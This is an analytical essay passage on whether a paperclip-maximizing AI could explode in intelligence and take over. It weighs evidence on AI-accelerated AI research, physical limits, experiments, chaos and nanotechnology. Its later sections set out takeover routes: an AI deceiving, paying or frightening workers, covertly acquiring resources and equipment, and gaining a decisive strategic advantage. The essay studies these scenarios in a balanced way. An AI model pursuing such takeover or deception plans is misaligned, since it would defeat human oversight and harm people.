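He is right about the trend, but it is better evidence for the other side. According to 80,000 Hours, research effort on chips rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold. That is a little over four doublings of effort and twenty of computing power, so each doubling of effort produced almost five doublings of computing power. In Jones's model, λ is then nearly five times as large as β, and r is about 1.8 if there is no duplicated work. Ideas did get harder to find, but much too slowly to have stopped an explosion if AI had been supplying the labour. However,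 this figure is for chips, which need factories as well as ideas. The evidence is much less clear for software, where the rounds are shorter.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. In chess programs, for example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in intelligence.

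Ord's discussion of measurement provides a reply. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The same programs are therefore improving linearly on one scale and exponentially on another, and there may be no fact about which scale is right. An asymptote would appear on both, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. This reply removes a reason to think that growth in intelligence must be slow, but it gives no reason to think that growth will be fast.

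Thorstad's remaining arguments concern bottlenecks and physical limits. Computing power is one possible bottleneck, but 27 observations are too few to show how severe it is. The physical limits are easier to quantify.

### How far there is to go

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) wrote *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They made a rough estimate of the room for improvement in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

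For software, Davidson and colleagues started from the brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations, and they guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person would be a 100,000-fold improvement, or five factors of ten. A model could also learn more efficiently than a brain, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution didn't select for the best possible algorithm. They allowed another four to twelve factors of ten for this and used the midpoint, eight, for a total of 13.

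The efficiency limit used for chips is Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Today's chips use roughly a million times that much energy for each calculation. The remaining room for improvement comes from making more chips and finding the energy to run them.

| Source of improvement | Room for improvement | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
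| Better chips | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 10⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| More chips, with the whole solar output | 10⁹ | 10³³ |

The gains in the last row require industry on the scale of the solar system, so they can't help an AI build that industry. The gains in the software row require no new factories. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling every year. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, it would take 27 years to gain the 13 factors of ten in the software row. At ten times that pace, it would take less than three years.

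These numbers have wide margins of error (the range for software alone is 9 to 17 factors of ten). They also measure efficiency, and nobody knows what a mind with 10¹³ times more effective compute could do that ours can't. Ord lists several ceilings that an AI might hit much earlier, including the limits of neural networks as a design and a shortage of data about things people never write down. Thorstad is right that growth has to stop somewhere, but physics alone would let it continue far beyond the level the rest of the chain requires.

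### What AI has done to AI research so far

El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that there were "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described, and that people had designed every major advance of the previous three years. A year later, there are measurements of the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, and these are harder to dismiss than Good's hypothesis.

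The easiest measures of how much AI speeds up AI research are also the least informative. Engineers at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI do three days of work for every day that a human researcher does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures, and notes that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

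The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

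The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit AI best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

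Public models don't show the acceleration clearly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the best models have risen on it in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR used Anthropic's own version of that index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the acceleration becomes visible when unreleased models are added. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, so its significance depends on how well the points measure capability.

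*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress would imply a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Progress comes from both bigger training runs and better algorithms, so if training runs are growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both experiments and thinking. If the two matter equally and only the thinking has sped up, the thinking must be faster by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Accounting for ideas getting harder to find raises the estimate to around ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about twelve times.

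Staff reports are weak evidence by themselves. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people tend to be bad at estimating their own speed-up. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, Redwood Research judged it very unlikely to be real in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Cotra's figure is similar to the new staff reports and was derived separately, which makes both more believable, but it carries over all of METR's uncertainty.

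Cotra's squaring step assumes that σ is 1. If σ were close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative analysis, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace without many more experiments. So METR's result, if right, is evidence against the most severe kind of compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew unusually fast.

None of this shows that r is above 1. A company with better tools has a higher k and makes faster progress, but that progress can still level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this distinction with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away. Higher research productivity can speed up development without raising that number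 above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that acceleration at Anthropic would sustain itself if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive. Even the disputed fourfold gain from the spring would have meant only a 9% increase in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index, too little to sustain acceleration over the period the paper covers. The paper predates METR's assessment, and it predicts that the effect per point will grow as models improve.

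METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that too. Lifland and colleagues had built a model of AI progress in which even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 there will be AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is roughly what superintelligence means here. These forecasts rely heavily on one assessment of one company, and they are also subject to Ord's warning that growth over a short period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

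### One system or many

The paperclip claim is about a single AI with a single goal, so it matters who benefits from fast growth. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In a paper from the same year, which Luuk quotes, he wrote that after a critical point self-improvement reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". He reasoned that an AI benefits directly from its own improvements, while a rival built on a different design might be unable to use them. He also expected a few deep insights about intelligence to matter more than a mass of detail.

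Hanson replied that innovation almost never works like that. Useful knowledge consists mostly of small improvements by many people, who copy, buy and sell them. Farming and industry each raised growth enormously, but no single village or factory outgrew all the others combined. Hanson expected AI to need a vast stock of knowledge that no small team could produce alone, and he expected the gains to spread.

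So far the world looks more like Hanson's description. Modern models learn from a huge amount of human writing, they cost billions of dollars, and several companies have models of similar ability. In Burtsev's model, if companies learn from one another, the industry as a whole can pass the critical threshold for an explosion even if no single company does.

The gap in ability between companies depends on how fast they are improving. Suppose two companies are on the same exponential path, with one six months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, even if it is no better at keeping secrets. So even if companies start close together, a fast enough takeoff could put one far ahead, as Yudkowsky expects, rather than keeping them close, as Hanson expects.

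Companies may also share less as the stakes rise. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But companies can also hire each other's staff and steal each other's models, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. If the leading developers stay close, a paperclip maximizer would be one of several very capable systems, and it would have to outmanoeuvre or bargain with others that have different goals.

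## How much new technology can be worked out by thinking

An AI that exists only as software can't dig up iron or launch a rocket. For the later steps in the chain, it needs new technology, probably including better robots and factories that run without people. Inventing that technology takes thinking, which an AI could do very quickly. It also requires finding out how the world behaves by building instruments, running experiments and waiting for results.

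The mix of thinking and experiment varies a lot between fields. A mathematician needs little besides thought, and a programmer needs a computer but gets an answer in seconds. Someone designing a bridge can calculate nearly all of it, because people have spent more than a century measuring the strength of steel. Someone developing a new alloy has to melt it, test it, and wait to see whether it corrodes. Particle physicists may spend a decade building a machine before they get any data.

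Designing a bridge once required experiments, as designing a new alloy does now. Later designers can use the results of old experiments, so how much new technology an AI could work out by thinking depends heavily on what it could learn from measurements people have already made.

### Thinking and waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the eight years shrink to three days, but the two years of waiting remain. The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is

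speed-up = 1 / (waiting share + thinking share / s)

where s is how much faster the thinking becomes. Here that is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1,000), or about 5. Making the thinking a million times faster would save only another three days.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
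| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Even a fivefold speedup could be enough to meet the claim's "few decades". If people would need a century to develop the technology for taking planets apart, and would spend a fifth of that time waiting, an AI could develop it in about twenty years.

The waiting might also shrink. Suppose the two years consist of eight three-month experiments, each with two possible results that determine what to try next. A human team runs the experiments one after another. An AI could work out beforehand which experiment should follow each possible result, then simultaneously run all 255 experiments it might need: one first experiment, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on. It would turn out not to need 247 of them, but the waiting would fall to three months,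 and the whole project would be almost 40 times faster.

If each experiment has ten possible results, running every stage at once would take 11 million experiments, too many to be practical. Running two stages at a time would take only 11 experiments per batch, and four batches would cut the waiting to one year. This requires extra equipment and an AI that can list the possible results in advance. If an experiment gives a result it didn't list, the AI has to think again before starting another batch.

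### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest case for how much can be worked out by thinking. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. People read the brightenings and dimmings as the ones and zeros of a message. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a picture. Nothing more arrives for ten years. By the third picture, physicists have a largely correct theory of how objects move in the senders' universe.

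The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim. The people talk them into providing internet access, read their physics papers, and get one of them to mix some vials that produce the first tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people. The senders are meant to represent us, and the people a fast AI.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps only as a rival to Newton's theory. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But ten bits can single out one possibility in 1,024, and a kilobyte (8,000 bits) one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. A physical theory written as a short computer program might fit in a kilobyte, and a photograph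 contains far more data than that.

The bits have to be relevant to the question, though. For an apple near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by at most about one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is a nanometre. One pixel of a webcam image covers perhaps a millimetre, so the camera doesn't record the difference, and an AI can't recover it by thinking. An AI could still come up with general relativity because the equations are elegant, but it could not learn from the apple that they are true. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the apple claim at length and rejected it.

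A real AI could look up general relativity, so the more useful part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns data that people have collected but never fully used. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good example. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Forethought, the research institute behind the estimates of AI's physical limits, reckons in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold had to learn from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

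Even in the story, someone has to mix the vials.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues more broadly that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the century after 1925 had gone at that speed, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

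The calculation uses Jones's model of research with estimates for the whole economy, where λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. To make progress ten times faster, research effort must first rise 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas then get harder to find, so keeping up that pace for ten years requires effort to grow by a further 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches humanity's. Over a decade, it grows about ten-million-fold, enough for more than three centuries of progress.

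So far, this treats research as pure thinking. Forethought therefore tries a version in which physical labour and equipment supply 30% of research effort and don't grow at all. On those figures the requirement rises from about 620-fold to about 7,000-fold, which is still tiny beside ten million. However, the formula lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. (In terms of the elasticity of substitution, it sets σ to 1.)

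A footnote gives a more pessimistic model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers start with the tasks they can do in parallel. Each additional researcher then has less to do except wait for experiments. Ten million times more research effort makes progress only 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find, and progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate, the average speedup over the ten years is about seven times, which gives about 70 years of progress. Forethought acknowledges that, under this model, the case for a full century of progress is no longer clear.

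Its best reply is that abundant AI thinking would change how people do experiments. If laboratory time is the scarce resource, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. AIs could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct human workers to run many more of the remaining experiments in parallel. Robots could later take over from the workers.

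Forethought also replies that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth of progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could make up for none in medicine or particle physics. This reply supports the paperclip claim less, because a maximizer needs particular technologies, and advances in number theory can't substitute for a way to smelt metal.

### Everyone wakes up with an IQ of 200

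Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that everybody wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster than the day before, and power stations would produce no more energy. People could now improve these machines more quickly, but Vinding thinks there is not much room for improvement. Most machines and power sources already achieve 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40% can double its efficiency 1.3 times before it reaches the limit, and one at 15% can double it 2.7 times.

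Vinding adds that computers have already provided a partial test of this idea. They have increased the world's calculating ability exponentially for decades, while economic growth has slowed slightly.

Vinding is clearly right about the first morning. The argument is weaker about the decades that follow, because a limit on efficiency restricts how much work an engine gets out of a litre of fuel, not how many engines there can be. By Forethought's figures, humans produce only about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. Many inventions also owed little to efficiency. Penicillin didn't improve on an existing machine, and the first transistors were valuable because of what people could build with them. Computers are also still about a million times less efficient than physics allows, as the estimates based on Landauer's limit showed.

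Vinding also says that building more engines takes mines, factories and time. In one way, the thought experiment overstates what an AI could do, because the eight billion people who wake up cleverer can still do physical work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic about how fast AI could advance science, but he too thinks the returns to intelligence diminish. He says greater intelligence doesn't make cells, animals or machinery work faster. Some questions lack data, some systems are too complicated or chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow people down. The laws of physics can never be broken. Amodei expects these limits to matter most at the beginning. Most of the limits other than physics loosen over time, because an intelligent system can find faster experiments or ways to avoid needing them.

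### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so a small error in measuring the present soon ruins any forecast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Imagine two balls that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance e apart. They hit its curved edge at slightly different places, where the surface faces slightly different ways. If the disk has radius R, the difference is an angle of at least e/R. The bounce doubles this angle. By the time the balls have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × e apart. With disks of radius 2 cm placed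 5 cm apart, that is five times the original distance, so after N bounces

error ≥ 5^N × starting error

Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming the ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, that error grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball forecast to hit the middle of a disk could miss it completely.

Better instruments help surprisingly little. If you aim the ball to within a millimetre, the error exceeds a disk's radius after two bounces. Even if you aim ten million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, the error takes only twelve bounces to grow that large.

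The weather is also chaotic, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for forecasting it at about ten days. AI Impacts gives an example of a story that chaos makes ridiculous, because no intelligence could calculate its chain of events in advance. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and this eventually leads to factories for killer nanomachines.

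*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the general argument would also rule out things people have already done. Humans can't predict chaotic systems either, and they still went to the Moon. To show that an AI couldn't do much better than us, you would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. The essay also points out that you can control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. Heninger notes that good pinball players similarly catch the ball and aim it at a few safe ramps, away from the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable.

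For inventing technology, this reply seems right. Engineers choose designs that behave predictably, so they would reject a gearbox whose motion depended on the position of one atom. Even AI Impacts accepts that greater intelligence gives some advantage in a chaotic system, and doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence. Chaos is a better objection to long, intricate plans that can't be adjusted along the way. Control also usually requires repeated measurement and correction, which brings back some of the waiting.

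### Simulating materials

If an AI could calculate exactly how any material would behave, it could skip a lot of laboratory work. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons since 1926, but they can't solve it exactly for most materials, because every electron affects every other. One atom of sodium and one of chlorine, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing the full state of those electrons on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

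So physicists use approximations. The computing time of one popular kind grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate kind grows with the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons the first takes a minute and the second takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the first would take two years and the second 19,000 years.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) argues that, because of these difficulties, we should not expect theory to make experiments unnecessary. A smarter AI would probably find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better, and a fast and accurate method may not exist, however intelligent the AI is.

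A simulation doesn't need to be exact to be useful, though. If a rough one can discard 99% of a million candidate materials, a laboratory has only 10,000 left to make, and a slower simulation can cut that number again. AlphaFold learned patterns that were good enough for many purposes without solving the exact equations, although it doesn't fully explain how a protein folds or everything the protein will do in the body.

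### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would consist of machines that could build objects atom by atom and copy themselves. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios both use it, because a single working machine could multiply without a factory, perhaps very fast. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed version that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity, cooling and simple fuels such as natural gas or propane to make large, atomically precise products made of diamond-like material.

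According to titotal, this group of researchers began work in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One of their papers simulated the most basic step, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leaves them there. At this scale the tool has to hold the atoms with a chemical bond, then break that bond without pulling them off the surface. In the simulations the best tool failed four times out of five. Two such tools would also stick together if they met. In a later simulation the tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

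The one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got to test the calculations. It started in 2008 and spent ten months trying to see individual atoms on a diamond surface, but obtained only a few blurry images. Its microscope felt the surface with a very fine tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back. The team switched to silicon, where it managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The problem with repairing tips on diamond, which stopped the original project, would have been very hard to predict from theory.

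*Grey goo is unlikely* raises a more general objection from chemistry. To make atoms react in exactly the right way, a tool has to hold and guide them from several sides at once, so it would have to be very much like an enzyme. Living cells already use enzymes and copy themselves, so tiny self-copying machines are certainly possible. It is unclear how much better than life they could be, and whether they could work with tougher materials.

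titotal guessed that diamond nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever come. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that the current rate is beside the point, and that we should ask what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The two turned out to agree on a lot. Both thought it at least 95% likely that physics allows something self-copying and more impressive than existing life, and both doubted that it would be made of diamond. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that a million superintelligences would manage some kind of powerful nanofactory in time, and admitted that the number was a guess.

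titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast AIs could get laboratory work done. titotal thought that human technicians would work at human speed, and that people would need more than a few years to build an automated laboratory to replace them. Kokotajlo thought the AIs could have people do only the manual work, and could have an automated laboratory in a year or two if a whole nation obeyed them.

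That last condition affects the order of events, because an AI that already commands a nation has most of what it wanted nanotechnology for. On Kokotajlo's assumptions, nanofactories are therefore more likely to come late in a takeover or after it than to be the secret weapon that starts it. The paperclip claim could still be true without them, because ordinary robots and factories could also build more of themselves, only more slowly.

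### Proofs, laboratories and organisations

The speed of AI mathematics is a poor guide to the speed of AI materials science, because new materials can take much longer to test. Independent mathematicians used proof-checkers to confirm the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after it was announced. Testing whether a new battery survives 1,000 charges takes four months if each cycle takes three hours. Engineers can test many batteries at once. They can also heat batteries to make them age faster, but then they need another experiment to find out whether hot batteries age in the same way as cool ones.

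In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. AI research happens on computers, so a shortage of laboratory equipment can't explain this failure. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the gap may not last.

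They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but their main argument is that the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and institutions adapt. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They call the belief that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles "technological determinism", and they note that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold it.

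History gives this view a lot of support. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, largely because their owners had to rearrange buildings and change working methods that had developed around steam power.

But a paperclip maximizer wouldn't have to wait for factory owners to adopt its inventions. It could build its own factory and design the building around its machines from the start. It could also act without waiting for permission. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI that ignored regulators would avoid that delay, but it would still have to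 wait for the trial, since nobody can tell whether a vaccine prevents an infection until enough people have had the chance to catch it.

So the argument is strongest before a takeover. At that stage, an AI without its own laboratories has to buy equipment from companies and rely on staff who work limited hours, while keeping them all from asking what the equipment is for. After a takeover, it no longer needs anyone's approval, but it still needs people to run the ports, power stations and laboratories. If it gets rid of them before it has robots that can replace them, its research stops.

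## Whether greater intelligence is enough to take control from humans

As long as an AI depends on human workers, it can carry out a plan they would hate only by deceiving, paying or frightening them, or by becoming so strong that their opinion no longer matters. The paperclip claim assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would succeed in at least one of these ways.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to overcome all opponents combined. The lead can be in weapons, money, knowledge or anything else that helps to win.

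An AI with this kind of lead wouldn't necessarily use it to take control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Whether or not that lead was decisive, the American government didn't use it to rule the world. An AI could also take control without a decisive advantage at the start. People might hand over control to AI a little at a time, because each step makes some company or army more effective, until they can no longer take it back.

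### Solving problems, achieving goals and holding power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived, though few people think of Stalin when they imagine a superintelligence.

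The definition mixes up solving problems, achieving goals and holding power. Richard Trevithick solved a very hard problem when he invented the high-pressure steam engine, but he died in poverty. An heir to a throne may hold great power without having solved anything. Achieving a goal usually takes some problem-solving ability and some power, plus the judgement to work on the right problems and the persistence to finish.

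Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, has a more useful definition of intelligence. Given the same time and resources, a more intelligent system achieves more of its goals on average. By this definition, what Stalin's army did doesn't count towards his intelligence. An AI that starts with almost no resources would have to use its intelligence to acquire them, and the paperclip claim is true only if it can do so quickly.

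An AI that started with $1 million would have to double its money almost 27 times to command $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. At 20% a year, an excellent long-run return for a human investor, that would take about a century. If the money doubled every year, it would take 27 years, and if it doubled every three months, less than seven. The AI couldn't do all of this by trading, because the last few doublings would mean buying a large part of the world economy, and governments would notice. But it might not need $100 trillion if a much smaller sum could buy the machines or allies it needed.

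Some arguments for takeover define intelligence very broadly. *AI can win a conflict against us* counts any trait that helps in making effective decisions as intelligence, and argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter. We would win even if there were as many chimpanzees as people and they all worked together. On this definition, it is nearly a truism that a far more intelligent AI would be dangerous. The claim that AI will become intelligent in this sense still needs evidence, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would be only weak evidence for it. Patel similarly argues that companies make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks isn't strongly correlated with power.

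The chimpanzee comparison also leaves out that humans dominate because many of them cooperate and each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. One person with no tools would probably lose a fight with a group of chimpanzees. An AI does inherit knowledge in a similar way, since it learns from a large share of everything people have written.

### Losing to a better player

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence much as a person loses at chess to Stockfish, a leading chess program. You can be sure that Stockfish will win even though you would have to be as good as Stockfish to know which moves it will play. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* list the objections that the chapter, "We'd Lose", answers, including that an AI is stuck inside a computer and that a decisive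 technological advantage would take a long time to develop.

Yudkowsky calls this combination of a predictable result and unpredictable steps Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. For example, a person from the tenth century who tried to list every way of cooling a room would not include air conditioning, and might not understand an air conditioner even after seeing one. Similarly, a superintelligence could defeat us with something we would never think to guard against.

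Nintil replies that the air conditioner depends on physics that nobody knew in the tenth century, whereas we know the relevant laws fairly well. The details of an AI's plan might surprise us, but we could probably predict that it would try to protect itself, acquire resources, get people to do things for it, and perhaps build robots. People can prepare for those steps without knowing the details. If we assume that the AI will always find another way, no defence is worth discussing, and no evidence could count against the argument.

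Chess also makes the contest look more even than it would be, because both sides start with the same pieces. An AI at the start of a takeover would own almost nothing, while its opponents would have all the armies, power stations and courts. A strong human player can beat Stockfish if the program starts without its queen. A big enough advantage in skill can make up for missing pieces, but chess doesn't show how big an AI's advantage would have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, so even if they are right, an AI that has only just reached IQ-200 performance might lose.

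### Feats that look impossible

People can also underestimate what skill makes possible. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* lists human feats that most of us would have called impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a 19-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter ride, and got the number of floors and windows right. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his drug trafficking business from prison.

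Readers of the post objected that intelligence explains little of these feats. Rainbolt credits practice, and his famous videos show only his best guesses. Guzmán had a brother running the cartel and associates who brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Bank robbers surrounded by police are usually better off surrendering, so Voss was persuading them to act in their own interest.

One reader offered a better example: Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. He never got out, reportedly because the group was planning to kill the Tsar and didn't want an escape to interfere. He had persuaded the guards he talked to every day, but his escape still depended on allies with other priorities.

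The objections are correct that these people had practice, money or contacts, but an AI can also get a great deal of practice, and it doesn't have to choose one specialty. Another reader pointed out that one person with one extreme skill is still part of ordinary life, but somebody with all of these skills at once would be something new. Language models can already answer questions on far more subjects than any person can. It is less clear that they can become exceptional at persuasion in the same way. A chess program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result each time, but setting up millions of realistic negotiations would be much harder.

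### Problems that are too easy or too hard

One objection is that intelligence has steeply diminishing returns. The political writer Richard Hanania argues this clearly in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, though he says that his confidence is low and that he is a novice on AI. In his view, extra intelligence is useless for very easy problems, such as 5 × 5 once you understand why it is 25, and barely matters for very hard ones. Someone with an IQ of 120 will have more sensible ideas about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but someone with an IQ of 160 may do no better than the person at 120. We notice the narrow range of problems in between, where some people succeed and others fail, because those are the problems we meet in exams and careers.

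Hanania considers world domination one of the problems that are too hard for greater intelligence to solve. A chess program can practise inside its computer because the simulated game is the same as the real one. To practise taking over the world, an AI would need a model of society, and it could test that model only on society itself. Society is also extremely complicated. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form 3 pairs, six form 15, and 8 billion form about 3 × 10¹⁹.

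The AI could instead improvise, outsmarting whoever stood in its way at each step, but the steps get harder. An AI that can manipulate a few engineers might fail against a government, and the longer it takes, the more time people have to adjust and build other AIs. Hanania suggests that a paperclip maximizer might foresee these problems and settle for making its company more efficient.

That last suggestion doesn't follow. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would still choose a small chance of turning the solar system into paperclips over a guarantee of one good factory, unless trying made it much more likely to lose everything.

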